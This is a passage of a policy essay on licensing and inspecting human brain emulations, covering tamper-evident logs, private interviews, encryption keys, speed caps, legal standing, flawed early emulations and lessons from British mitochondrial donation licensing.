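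An emulation regulator would need both prison visitors' access and the animal unit's sanctions, because the visitors can see a great deal but change little, and the unit can take away a laboratory's licence but rarely discovers a breach by itself.

The treaty might already apply to emulations. It covers public or private custodial settings that a person may not leave at will, where an authority has ordered, prompted or consented to the detention. A government that licensed a company to hold an emulation that could not leave would arguably have consented. Whether the treaty applied would then depend on whether an emulation is a "person", a word the treaty does not define.

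### Chomanski's evidence against central oversight

Chomanski doubts that any central body would protect emulations well. Chomanski draws on three kinds of oversight, and the evidence is of uneven strength.

On child protection, he cites Russell, Kerwin and Halverson (2018), and the research they review, as finding that mandatory reporting and official investigations have no effect on children's wellbeing. He adds that internal restraints on abuse would be weaker for emulations, because parents usually love their children but creators may not love their emulations. Fair comparisons are hard to make in such studies because agencies investigate families where children are already doing badly. Economists have avoided this problem by comparing children whose cases went more or less at random to caseworkers who differed in how readily they removed children. In Illinois, Joseph Doyle found in 2007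 that children on the borderline of removal, especially older ones, tended to do better if they stayed at home. In Michigan, Max Gross and Jason Baron found in 2022 that removal made borderline children safer and improved their schooling, and that the gains came after most had returned to parents who had improved.

These two studies do not refute Chomanski's claim, because they measure removal, which is more drastic than investigation. But they suggest that results depend on what an agency does after it finds a problem. Much as in the Michigan pattern, an inspector who suspected that an emulation was being mistreated could move the run to another host for some months, then let the emulation choose whether to go back.

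Chomanski's second example is the research ethics committee, known in America as an institutional review board. He cites Todd Zywicki, a critic of the boards, and three other papers on the lack of a workable measure of how well they perform. Without such a measure, nobody can show that the boards fail either. Their history gives some support to both critics and defenders. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld treatment. A panel of experts reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. It stopped in 1972, after a former employee, Peter Buxtun, told a journalist about it. Two years later Congress required review boards, a different kind of committee from the panel that had let the study continue.

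The third danger is capture of the licensing body. Chomanski's only support for this is Freiman's prediction about parental licensing, which Chomanski admits is speculative because no such system exists. The prediction is still reasonable for emulations, whose holders would be few, rich and well informed.

Chomanski's comments on American animal law are more useful to someone drafting a licence. The Animal Welfare Act leaves out farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most. British law covers rats and mice, and 19,670 of the 22,204 animals involved in the 2024 breaches were mice. An American inspector could have enforced the Act perfectly and recorded none of those mice. Similarly, a sentience ban that defined emulations too narrowly, for instance as complete copies of a brain, could leave partial or damaged ones uninspected.

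### Birch's licence for work that might create sentience

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, addresses that gap in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He would require a licence for companies that try to create artificial systems with a realistic possibility of sentience, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so by accident. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice that includes openness about its work. If no code existed, the company might have to help pay for writing one. Birch lists brain emulation among the ways someone might create a sentient system.

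The consent exception applies to a company that intends to make a person and has a signed consent form. Birch's licence would also apply to a laboratory that was modelling part of a brain for a drug trial and had no donor in mind. He adds that regulation should anticipate where the technology could plausibly go. For emulations, this means writing the rules while the best models are still of flies.

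Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, judge which precautions are proportionate to the risk. This partly addresses the worry about capture, because a holder can spend years cultivating a permanent official but does not know in advance who will sit on a randomly chosen panel. The holder could still influence the experts, since for a long time most people who understood emulation would work for companies that made emulations. Panels are also better suited to setting standards than to enforcing them. A panel could decide in two weekends whether 15 days of solitude is too long, but it would need more time to find out whether a particular run had exceeded that limit.

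### What inspecting an emulation would involve

An inspector would start with logs. The licence could require a record of every start, pause, copy, restoration, edit and change of speed. To stop a holder from rewriting the record later, each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it. Altering one entry changes its code, which then no longer matches the code stored in the next entry, so the holder would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. If the holder also sends the latest code to the regulator every hour, the regulator can detect that too.

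A log covers only what the machines record, so the inspector must also look for unlogged runs. Running an emulation takes a roughly known amount of computing. If a data centre's processors did enough work for 1,000 emulations at a speed factor of 1 and the log shows 940, the other 60 need explaining. Electricity meters are too crude for this, since one accurate to 2% could miss 20 hidden runs in 1,000. Counters inside each processor would be more precise, if the holder could not tamper with them.

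An emulation is harder to interview in private than a prisoner, for whom a closed door is usually enough. The holder's computers carry every word to and from the emulation, so the holder could record the conversation or substitute a contented run for the one the inspector picked. The inspector could bring a separate machine, pause the run, move its saved state across and hold the interview there. But the emulation would return with the interview in its memory, and a holder who can read saved states could read it. The emulation could choose to be restored to the moment before the interview, but it would then forget having asked for help. It would be safer to move anyone who makes a serious complaint to a new host straight away.

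The inspector should choose which runs to interview, and should choose at random. Suppose a holder has 100 runs and mistreats five of them. Ten random interviews would have a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. Raising that to 95% would take about 45 interviews. Small samples reveal widespread neglect but easily miss a few victims. The emulations' own channel to the outside is a better way to find those few than any visit.

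### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect a private computer without exposing what is on it. The inspector would have full access to the machine, report whether it had found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the inspection. If its source code were public, everyone affected could check how it worked.

Limiting the size of an inspector's report protects privacy. An inspector that may send only "yes" or "no" passes on at most one bit of information, however many private memories it has read. With eight permitted answers, such as "solitude beyond the limit" or "unrecorded edit", it would pass on at most three bits. The holder's trade secrets and the emulation's private letters would not be disclosed.

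The holder could show a software inspector a false copy of the system, so the inspector would have to run on hardware that the regulator trusts and read the processors' memory directly. Publishing the inspector's code would not be enough to check it if its judgement depended on billions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret. Bostrom and Shulman warn that when software enforces a treaty, one party may lack the skill to detect a hidden flaw that the other has planted.

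An inspector that forgets what it saw also destroys the evidence. Suppose a holder mistreats the emulation in ten of 1,000 runs, and the inspector judges each run correctly 95% of the time. It would flag nine or ten of the mistreated runs and about 50 that were fine. Roughly five accusations in six would be false, and nobody could check the evidence for any of them. The inspector should therefore encrypt its evidence before it forgets, and a court should hold the key. That would keep the emulation's memories from the public, the regulator's staff and the holder, unless a judge found reason to open the file.

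An inspection program good enough to recognise human misery in a stream of neural activity might itself be sentient, and a sentience ban would then forbid it. The consent exception would apply only if the inspector were an emulation of a consenting person. Each inspection would then end with the erasure of the emulation's latest memories, perhaps of hours spent looking at cruelty, which resembles what Sandberg called a partial death. Some people might volunteer. A simpler program that nobody suspects of sentience would avoid the problem but would probably make more mistakes.

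### Encryption keeps out the inspector too

Encrypting a simulation would shut out an inspector just as it shuts out a holder. Bostrom and Shulman note that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. An encrypted run might belong to someone whose privacy is secure or, equally, to a captive whose jailer has the only key.

If an emulation is encrypted and only it has the key, it can let an inspector in, but a license holder could threaten it until it refused, and a severely confused emulation might not understand the request. If the inspectorate has a key to every emulation, thieves and hostile governments could gain access to all of them by breaking into one office. Bostrom and Shulman expect attacks on digital populations to be tempting, because the attacker can seize the victims' hardware undamaged.

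Dividing the key is better than either. The emulation, the inspectorate and a guardian outside government could each hold a part, with any two able to unlock the run. In ordinary cases the emulation and the inspector would open it together. If the emulation did not respond, the inspector and the guardian could act without it. The holder would have no part. The weakness is that a government could force the inspectorate and the guardian to cooperate against the emulation, so the emulation and its adviser should at least learn of every unlocking.

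Most inspections would not need the key to an emulation's encrypted data. Without it, an inspector can still see when a run started, how fast it runs, how often the holder has paused or restored it, and whether it still sends messages. A run that has sent no messages for three months of subjective time deserves a visit, whatever its memories contain. Reading an emulation's mind could then be a last resort that requires a court order, as searching a home does.

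### A century between visits

If inspectors came once a year, which is more often than they visit the average British laboratory, an emulation running at 100 times human speed would be alone with its holder for a century of subjective time between visits.

| Speed factor | Experience between yearly visits | Experience between weekly visits | Calendar gap that gives 30 days of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
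| 1 | 1 year | 7 days | 30 days |
| 10 | 10 years | 70 days | 3 days |
| 100 | 100 years | 1.9 years | 7.2 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 19 years | 43 minutes |

Deadlines for acting on a report would also be longer for a sped-up emulation. A British minister has 28 days to answer an Urgent Notification, which would be more than seven and a half years for an emulation running at 100 times human speed.

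More visits would solve this only at modest speeds. Suppose an emulation must have a one-hour interview after every 30 days it experiences, and that it slows to a speed factor of 1 to talk. At a speed factor of 100, it would need an interview after every 7.2 hours of running, or about 1,070 a year. An inspector who held four a day for 220 days would manage 880, so one such emulation would occupy more than one full-time inspector. At a speed factor of 1,000, the emulation would spend 58% of its calendar time in interviews. It could never average more than about 720 times human speed on any hardware, because each 30 days of experience would take at least an hour.

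Software could monitor an emulation continuously and keep pace with it, but false alarms would multiply with the speed. At a speed factor of 1,000, a system that raised one false alarm per 30 days of the emulation's experience would raise about 33 each calendar day. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The emulation would also be under permanent observation, perhaps for centuries of its own time, which is a harm in itself and longer than any prisoner has endured.

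A cap on speed is easier to enforce. Processor counters would show a breach without anyone reading the emulation's thoughts, and human friends, doctors and lawyers could keep up with the emulation. The cap would hold back emulations that want to think quickly and holders who want the work done sooner. A regulator could set a low limit, perhaps 10 times human speed, and raise it for a particular emulation only after the holder had paid for enough inspectors' visits that the emulation would experience less than a month between them.

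### Who speaks for the emulation?

An inspector works for the public and may decide that one emulation's complaint is not worth a dispute with an important licence holder, so the emulation also needs someone on its side. In English law, an independent advocate helps people say what they want, for instance when a hospital detains them under mental health law, and passes it on even if it is unwise. Someone who makes decisions for a person without capacity must instead act in that person's best interests, which may differ from their wishes. A competent emulation should have an advocate, and a flawed one may need both an advocate and a decision-maker. These should be different people, because someone who must decide what is good for the emulation will be tempted to soften what it says.

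If talking fails, someone must be able to go to court. The American state laws against AI personhood would stop an AI system from doing so. Whether they would also stop an emulation depends on their wording.

| State | Status | What the text does | Would it reach an emulation of a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" | Only if a court classed an emulation as AI or as an object |
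| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | Excludes AI from the legal meaning of "person" | The same question arises |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI or inanimate objects | More likely, since it also bars recognition |
| Ohio | Bill, in committee in April 2026 | Denies personhood to any system able to simulate humanlike cognitive functions | Almost certainly |
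| Missouri | Bill | Treats AI systems as non-sentient for all purposes of state law | If it did, it would contradict the reason for having welfare conditions |

An emulation's lawyer would probably argue that nobody designed it, because it reproduces a particular human being, whereas engineers write or train AI systems to perform tasks. In Idaho, the lawyer could add that the court would only be accepting that the donor's personhood had continued, not granting it anew. Rothblatt's suggestion that a court might cancel the death certificate would support this. Utah's ban on recognising personhood seems to rule out that argument, unless the judge accepts that an emulation is not AI. Legislators had chatbots and rivers in mind, and some would probably be surprised to find that they had also decided the legal status of people emulated after death.

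Federal courts might be slightly open to emulations even when state courts are not. In 2018 a US appeals court ruled on a copyright suit brought in the name of a macaque that had taken its own photograph. It held that an animal could meet the constitutional requirements for bringing a suit, but that the Copyright Act did not let animals sue. An emulation might likewise have a real injury but no statute that gives it a claim.

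The licence can work around this in two ways. The regulator could enforce the conditions in its own name, as British inspectors do for mice, which have no standing in court. It would not have to decide whether the emulation is a person, but it would have to be willing to use its powers, and the animal unit's 139 pieces of advice suggest it may not be. Alternatively, Ines could sign a contract before the scan, while she is still indisputably a person, in which the company promises to meet the licence conditions. The contract would allow her sister and an independent charity to sue if the company did not, and a court would have to decide only whether the company had kept its promise to Ines. More than one person or organisation should have the right to sue, because her sister may die, fall out with the emulation or accept money to stay silent.

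## How are the first emulations made when early attempts will be flawed?

The earliest emulations may be unable to form clear wishes, which would make it hard for an advocate or a court to help them. Modellers will have to guess the parameter values that a scan leaves undetermined, run the model and correct its faults. Until they get it right, each run may create a person who is confused, in pain or unable to form a sentence. Such a person cannot approve their creation afterwards, ask for a pause or answer an inspector's questions. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of".

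### Emma

The main example in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the story of Emma, shows how badly early attempts could go. In 2080, a company called OpenMind has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. For its first human emulation, it collects brain scans from thousands of eager volunteers and sets many of the model's values to the average across all of them. Emma is at first too disorganised to have beliefs or desires, and engineers adjust her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis, probably with sensations and emotions. She can think coherently only after about another million years.

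OpenMind then tests whether Emma's goals are safe. The tests take just under two calendar years, during which she experiences about ten million years and her copies experience ten billion more. Bradley and Saad use the story to identify ten ways of wronging an emulation, not to forecast what will happen. Most of these wrongs, such as deception and exploitation, require a mind with beliefs or a job, but three clearly begin before Emma is coherent.

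| Wrong done to Emma before she is coherent | Would the licence conditions have caught it? |
|---|---|
| OpenMind creates her for its own purposes, knowing that the process will harm her | The donor checks would probably pass all the volunteers. But a consent exception covers a copy of one consenting person, and Emma is a copy of nobody, so the regulator should refuse the licence. |
| OpenMind destroys early versions that threaten no one | Only if the licence forbids deletion that the emulation has not requested. Early versions of Emma can't request anything, so OpenMind would have to keep them all. |
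| She suffers, partly from confusion and mental impairment | Interviews and questionnaires would fail. Monitoring her simulated neurons might help, but her brain states are far outside the normal human range, so nobody could be sure what they mean. |

The caps on speed and runs would have stopped OpenMind more reliably than any test of consent. A single run at 10 times real speed would need 100,000 calendar years to get through a million years of experience, so OpenMind could finish within its staff's lifetime only by breaking one of the caps.

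Keeping backups would not solve the problem either. Bradley and Saad argue that backups reduce wrongful destruction but increase wrongful creation, and they see no reasonable rule for deciding when to make one. They also point out that Emma's consent cannot authorise the process that makes her able to consent.

A licensed company would copy one person, and a scan of one working brain should be a much better starting point than an average of thousands of brains. Nobody knows how much adjustment the emulation would still need. Suppose the modellers have narrowed the uncertainty to 20 settings with three plausible values each, and need ten minutes of the emulation's experience to judge each version. If they can adjust the settings one at a time, they need 60 runs, or ten hours of experience. If every setting affects all the others and they have to try every combination, they need about 3.5 billion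 runs, or 66,000 years of experience. Real modellers would search more efficiently, but the example shows why a regulator should ask how strongly the unknown settings interact before it allows anyone to run a human emulation.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who has long worked towards emulation, also raises this concern. The abstract of his workshop paper *From Structure to Self* lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical problems (Koene, 2025).

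### Building a mind in parts

In the IEET essay, Rothblatt proposed creating a conscious being only at the last step, so that there would be no one to suffer before then. Developers would start with moral reasoning and run simulations until it matched the original person's. They would then add pain, pleasure and the other feelings, all ending in a "black box" with no self-awareness. Engineers would confirm with instruments that the feelings were real, although nobody would be feeling them. The person's memories and habits of thought would form a third module. A "consciousness bridge" would then join the modules and create someone who could be a research subject.

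The developers would need approval before switching on the bridge. Rothblatt suggested that they first ask to briefly join only a small part of each module, just as drug companies start by giving a healthy volunteer a very small dose. If the subject felt no pain or fear, they could ask for more.

Her claim that nobody suffers before the modules are joined comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. As she reads him, pain without a self to organise it can "hurt like hell" without anyone suffering, and most animals are in this condition. A regulator who accepted the argument would have to stop protecting laboratory mice, and perhaps newborn babies. Sandberg instead recommends assuming that emulated animals may feel as much as real ones.

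It is also hard to see how her instruments could show both that a feeling is real and that nobody has it. If they only detect the signals that normally accompany a feeling, someone in the black box could still be in agony.

Her modules fit badly with brain emulation in any case, because a scan captures a single network in which the same synapses store memories and do the thinking. Modellers could run one region on its own, but they could not extract reasoning without the feelings.

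A disconnected part of a brain may also have experiences of its own. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. If a researcher flashes a word to the right half, the patient says they saw nothing, because the left half usually controls speech. But the left hand, which the right half controls, picks out the matching object. When one boy was asked what job he wanted, his right half answered racing driver and his left half answered draftsman. Researchers disagree about whether such patients have two streams of consciousness, but the cases give a regulator no reason to assume that half an emulated brain is not conscious.

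The time limit in Rothblatt's plan is useful because a ten-minute run at a speed factor of 1 can cause at most ten minutes of suffering. Running only a "small sliver" of a mind does not reliably limit suffering, because someone who wakes without language or memory could be more frightened than someone who wakes with both. A licence should therefore allow longer runs only in stages, and it should not assume that partial minds are safer.

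Rothblatt admitted that developers may create "some tortured minds" by accident. She also predicted that the first mindclones would have little formal protection, because regulators would see "just code". Laws that declare all AI systems non-sentient would make this more likely for emulations.

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) proposes a phased approach that does not depend on the early stages being painless. Organisations would move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious or to have richer experiences, following strict safety procedures throughout and consulting outside experts about whether to continue. For emulation, the phases might run from single cells and pieces of tissue to worms, flies, mice and finally a human brain.

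This is more cautious than Rothblatt's plan, which asks for approval only when developers want to join the modules. But the principles are voluntary, and the organisation consults the experts but doesn't have to follow their advice. OpenMind also progressed from flies to monkeys, and that did not help Emma. Under a licence, the regulator would make the decision at each phase.

Butlin and Lappas also limit their principles to the period up to the first plausibly conscious systems, and say that different principles will be needed once developers can confidently expect a system to be conscious. An accurate human emulation would probably belong to that later period, so their phases can govern the work that leads to the first human run but not the run itself. The final step cannot be gradual either, because the company can practise on simpler animals such as mice but not on a simpler version of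 Ines.

### What accuracy tests can show

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) defines fidelity as how closely an emulation corresponds to the original person. The aim is to match that person rather than to score highly on tests, so if the donor had dyslexia, an accurate emulation should have it too.

They describe two kinds of tests. Network tests compare patterns of activity, such as how often neurons fire, how closely groups of them fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose errors in the simulation method. For example, a computer advances a simulated brain in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons fire in unison when real ones would not. Halving the step typically doubles the computing. An emulation that costs $50,000 a year would then cost $100,000 and need twice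 the deposit, so a holder has a financial reason to tolerate the fault.

Behavioural tests cover memory, language, planning, movement and social understanding. In one, the subject sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has to name the colour of the ink. The testers can also ask about personal memories, because software that traces a brain can miss synapses, and the gaps might appear in the emulation as amnesia. The donor would take the same tests before the scan. Linssen and Koene suggest testing the emulation directly after the upload, because its new existence may later change its personality and goals even without a fault.

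An emulation could pass every test and still be flawed. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. Some processes inside cells have effects that are very hard to detect without a specific test, and an emulation that passes at first could be gradually damaged by running for a long time at too low a fidelity. Passing every test also would not show that an emulation is conscious. According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, while a duplicate has the same relevant physical properties and causes.

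Linssen and Koene also recommend checking a model against versions with different time steps or numerical precision, since these are easy to run. This is sound practice for a weather model, but each version of a human brain model may be another person, whom the modellers start for comparison and then no longer need.

The licence could reduce the number of such people by ordering the tests so that most faults appear before anyone is likely to be awake. Nobody appears to have proposed such a sequence for emulations. The one below draws on drug trials and anaesthesia:

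1. The modellers test single cells and small circuits against recordings from living tissue.
2. They fit the model to some of the recordings of the donor's living brain, and then test whether each region predicts the recordings they held back.
3. They run the whole brain under a simulated anaesthetic and compare it with recordings of the donor under a real one.
4. They wake the emulation for a few minutes at a speed factor of 1, with a familiar person present and an alarm that pauses the run at signs of distress.

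The anaesthetised run is the most valuable step because it exercises the whole network with the least risk of suffering. But a model that lacks the right receptors would not respond to the simulated drug, and the emulation might be awake while everyone believed it was unconscious. One check is to stimulate the network and measure how complex its response is. Researchers have used this method to help tell conscious patients from unconscious ones, but nobody has tested it on an emulation.

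### What animals can establish

Animal emulations could answer many engineering questions. Researchers could record from an animal's brain more invasively than from a donor's, scan it, and compare the emulation's behaviour with the animal's earlier behaviour. They could repeat this until they knew how often the method fails. If 60 mouse emulations in a row succeed, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. To show that it is below 1%, they would need about 300 successes in a row.

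That failure rate would apply only to mice. A human brain has more than 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so faults too rare to matter in a mouse could be common in a person. Mice also have no language, so tests on them can't detect damage to it, and they can't describe their memories or pain. Animal work can therefore make the first human run less likely to go wrong, but it can't show what that run will be like.

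The animal work would also cause harm, because researchers would operate on and kill living animals, and the failed emulations might suffer too. A regulator that demanded 300 successes would be requiring all of this to protect one person, and would need to justify the number.

### Repair, pause, care or deletion

Suppose the first emulation made from Ines's scan wakes unable to understand speech and begins to scream. The alarm pauses it after four minutes, which ends the distress, and engineers can examine the saved state for as long as they like without running it.

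If the engineers find the cause, such as missing synapses in the regions that handle speech, they can repair the saved state and let the same run continue, with the memory of four terrible minutes intact. Or they can correct the model and start again from the scan, leaving the first run in storage. A restart replaces the patient instead of treating her. The difference may seem small after four minutes, which some people would rather not remember, but a restart after a year would abandon someone who had lived that long. The licence should require repair unless the engineers can show that it is impossible.

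An emulation that cannot be repaired but is not in distress needs care. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's principle that if "pulling the plug" on a comparable biological human would be unethical, so would doing it to the emulation. The comparison does not rule out every withdrawal of support, since doctors in England may stop life-sustaining treatment when it is no longer in a patient's best interests. Gizmodo quotes Sandberg's concern about emulations whose existence is "not worth experiencing" or who cannot express their wishes. Stopping would be easiest to defend in those cases.

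Stopping an emulation need not mean deleting it. A flawed emulation cannot weigh the reasons for deletion, so by default independent custodians should keep its saved state in case someone finds a way to repair it. Only a court or an independent decision-maker should be able to order deletion.

A company that makes 200 failed attempts could accumulate 200 stored patients, each of whom may have a claim to revival when the methods improve. Linssen and Koene want the law to establish clearly who is liable for defects that arise in the upload. If the licence required the full $2.5 million deposit for each failed run, 200 failures would tie up $500 million. The company would then have a strong reason to test thoroughly before it started anyone, but also to hide failures, so the rule would depend on an accurate log of every start.

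Waiting is often better than any of these remedies, since an unused scan harms nobody. A donor who hopes to survive has the most reason to want the company to wait for better methods. Pressure to start early will come mainly from investors, researchers and grieving relatives.

### Can the donor decide in advance?

Donors could leave instructions about flawed emulations, much as patients write advance directives in case they lose the ability to decide. A donor might write, "If it cannot recognise my sister, switch it off." The licence could give these instructions some force, but how much should depend on the emulation's condition.

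A donor's directive is easiest to follow when the emulation is suffering, unable to make its own decisions and beyond repair, because pausing it, as the donor wished, is also what anyone would think best for it. A directive could also settle questions that arise before any emulation wakes, such as how many attempts the company may make and how accurate the model must be.

If the emulation is impaired but content, the directive conflicts with the interests of the person it affects. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. He argued in 1993 that if she had earlier refused life-saving treatment in this condition, doctors should respect the refusal. The law professor Rebecca Dresser objected that this would sacrifice a living woman's interests to values she no longer held. In the Netherlands in 2016, a doctor ended the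 life of a woman with advanced dementia who had signed a euthanasia directive. The doctor had put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she moved. The courts acquitted the doctor, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may follow such directives.

Dworkin's argument is weaker for emulations, because it assumes that the person who signs the directive and the patient are the same person. If the emulation is someone new, Ines's directive is an order to end another person's life. English law would be a safer model. It allows people to refuse treatment in advance but not to demand to be killed, and a refusal does not apply if they have since acted in a way that clearly conflicts with it. An emulation that enjoys music and reaches for its visitors has arguably acted in conflict with Ines's directive.

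The hardest case for any directive is an emulation that is competent but different from the donor. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a patient with Parkinson's disease who leaves a directive requiring her treatment to preserve her personality. Electrical stimulation of her brain relieves her tremors but makes her more impulsive and gives her new interests. When doctors offer an adjustment that might restore her old personality, she refuses because she likes who she has become. Zohny and Savulescu conclude that directives are poorly suited to such cases. An emulation in her position can state its own wishes, so the licence should let it refuse a "repair" that would turn it back into the donor, even if the donor demanded one in writing.

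### Telling a repair from asking again

Some flawed emulations will have to be restarted, and a licence holder could use restarts to get around the rule that an emulation's first answer is binding. The licence therefore needs a way to decide whether a run is faulty that does not depend on what the emulation thinks of being an emulation.

Suppose 30% of runs would produce an emulation that approves, and the holder restarts after every fault until a run passes the competence test. If emulations that would approve and those that wouldn't fail the test equally often, the chance that the first binding answer is a yes stays at 30%, however many restarts there are. If those that wouldn't approve fail more often, the chance rises above 30%.

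| How the regulator identifies a fault | Chance that the binding answer is a yes |
|---|---|
| The test fails willing and reluctant runs equally often | 30% |
| The test fails 10% of willing runs and 40% of reluctant ones | 39% |
| The holder may call any refusal a fault, up to ten starts | 97% |

The result in the middle row could occur without dishonesty. An emulation horrified to find itself in a computer will concentrate badly and score poorly on attention tests. The assessor should let it rest and repeat the test before recording a failure.

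The following rules for telling a repair from a second request are a proposal, drawn partly from the way researchers register clinical trials in advance:

- Before the first run, the holder registers the tests, the donor's scores and the results that will count as a fault.
- An independent panel decides whether there is a fault. It sees the test scores and the network activity, but not what the emulation has said about its creation, its holder or its work.
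- Before any repair, the engineers name the cause, such as missing synapses or too long a time step, and predict which scores will improve. If those scores do not improve, the repair has failed, even if the emulation is now more cheerful.
- The holder may make only a few restarts, and all the faulty runs together may experience only a few hours, before the regulator reviews the whole project.

Objections from faulty runs should not be binding in the way a competent run's refusal is, but the regulator should keep a record of them. If five damaged runs beg for it to stop, the cause may be the damage, or it may be something about being an emulation that a sixth run would feel too. The assessor should tell any later run about these objections, as well as about the answers of competent runs.

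These rules do not fully resolve the case of a competent, deeply depressed emulation that refuses to approve of its creation. The cause might be an error in the model, such as too little simulated dopamine, or the emulation might have understood its situation correctly. The panel could compare the emulation's dopamine system with the donor's recordings. If there was an error, the panel could offer to correct it in the same run, and the emulation could accept or decline the correction. If it accepted, it would remember having refused approval, and it could ask the assessor to reopen the question if it later felt differently. The holder could not restart the scan with the corrected model, because a competent person had already answered.

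## Does a licensed exception protect better than a ban without one?

Licence conditions apply only if the law allows somebody to start a human emulation. A legislature could instead ban this outright and do without the assessors, custodians and inspectors.

### Halt, delay, compete or supervise

Metzinger would allow nobody to create emulations until at least 2050, because he thinks no one yet knows enough about suffering in machines to take the risk. Inspectors would also have an easier job under a ban, because they would have to find emulations but not judge how they feel.

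In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad would delay emulations, and AI systems more advanced than today's leading models, until someone has an adequate plan for making them both safe and well treated, rather than until a set date. They don't need to be sure that an emulation would be conscious. They argue that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would be enough, because OpenMind's tests cover so many lifetimes and copies.

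They concede that a global moratorium is "perhaps unrealistic" and offer weaker policies. Governments could fund research on AI safety and consciousness, or prohibit particular designs, such as those that show the main signs of consciousness, which would probably still rule out accurate emulations. They could also tax a system according to how many signs of consciousness it shows, multiplied by how badly its owner would be treating it if it were conscious. An accurate emulation would score near the maximum for signs of consciousness, so the tax would depend almost entirely on its treatment. But a rich owner could pay the tax and treat the emulation cruelly, which a licence condition would not allow.

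The fourth policy is legal protection for AI systems that might have interests. This protection does not depend on whether creating them is legal, so a state could forbid emulation and still protect any emulation that someone made illegally.

Chomanski opposes both banning emulations and leaving their creation unregulated. Without rules, corrupt people could easily gain unchecked power over emulations. A ban would give up whatever good emulations might do, and it could leave their creation to unscrupulous people on black markets. He wants some way to vet creators, monitor them and punish abuse, although he doubts that one central agency would do this well.

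Rothblatt puts far more trust in a central authority. In the IEET essay she argues that nobody can have a right to decide whether to be born. Parents consent for a baby, so she thinks an ethics committee can consent for a software mind if it puts that mind's interests first. Under her proposal, a body such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would certify the software before companies could sell it.

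She expects demand to overcome any remaining objections. In the 1980s she started a company that tracked trucks by satellite, and many people thought the drivers would rip the devices off their cabs. The drivers kept them because they earned more with them. But those drivers were the people being tracked, whereas the customers for emulations would include employers and relatives who would never have to live as one.

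Nobody can test these policies on emulations yet, but two earlier attempts to create people with new techniques offer some evidence. One was made under a British licence and the other in breach of Chinese rules.

### Britain's licence to create children

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that release energy from food. They carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause blindness, heart failure or early death. In the British form of mitochondrial donation, an embryologist moves the parents' nuclear DNA from their fertilised egg into a donor's fertilised egg whose own nuclear DNA has been removed. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents and most of its mitochondria from the donor.

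British law forbids fertility clinics from implanting embryos with altered DNA. In 2008 Parliament allowed ministers to make an exception for techniques that prevent serious mitochondrial disease. They did so in *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015), which both Houses had to approve. The Commons voted 382 to 128 in favour, and the Lords voted 280 to 48 against an attempt to block the rules, according to Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015).

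The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics, explained the licensing system in a letter, *Introduction of new licensing and regulatory system for mitochondrial donation* (2015). No clinic could apply until an expert panel had considered further laboratory tests. A clinic first needed a licence for the technique. The HFEA would assess its premises and test its embryologists, and only embryologists who passed could do the work. The clinic then had to apply separately for each patient and show a significant risk that her child would have a serious mitochondrial disease. The HFEA approved "cautious clinical use" in 2016 and licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, the only licence that BioNews records.

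*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Newcastle programme received 196 referrals. Many women withdrew, became pregnant naturally or were not well enough for treatment. The clinic offered 36 others a test to select embryos with few faulty mitochondria. It applied to the HFEA for the women who needed a donor, and the HFEA had approved all 32 applications it had decided on.

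This resembles the Human Tissue Authority's record of approving every living organ donation. The reason is probably similar, since the clinic screened its patients before it applied. The HFEA also approves only patients with no other option, such as a woman who could not otherwise have a healthy child genetically related to her. A last-resort rule for emulation might admit a dying donor who hopes to survive, but it would turn away a company that wants an emulated translator and could hire a human one.

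The number of patients the HFEA had approved for mitochondrial donation grew slowly, from 32 by May 2023 (HFEA, *Mitochondrial donation treatment*, 2023) to 35 by July 2025 (HFEA, 2025). *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* reports that eight of the 22 patients who reached the stage of fertilising eggs for the transfer became pregnant. Seven of them had given birth to eight children, including twins, and the eighth was still pregnant. Editorji's *UK achieves 8 healthy births with mitochondrial donation* contrasts this with an early projection of 150 births a year.

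### What the follow-up has found

All eight children were healthy at birth. When McFarland and colleagues reported on them, all were developing normally and the oldest was five. One had needed treatment for a heart rhythm disorder and high blood fats. Another had a form of infant epilepsy that stopped without treatment. The doctors could not tell whether the technique had contributed to either, because fertility treatment and the mothers' own illnesses can also cause problems.

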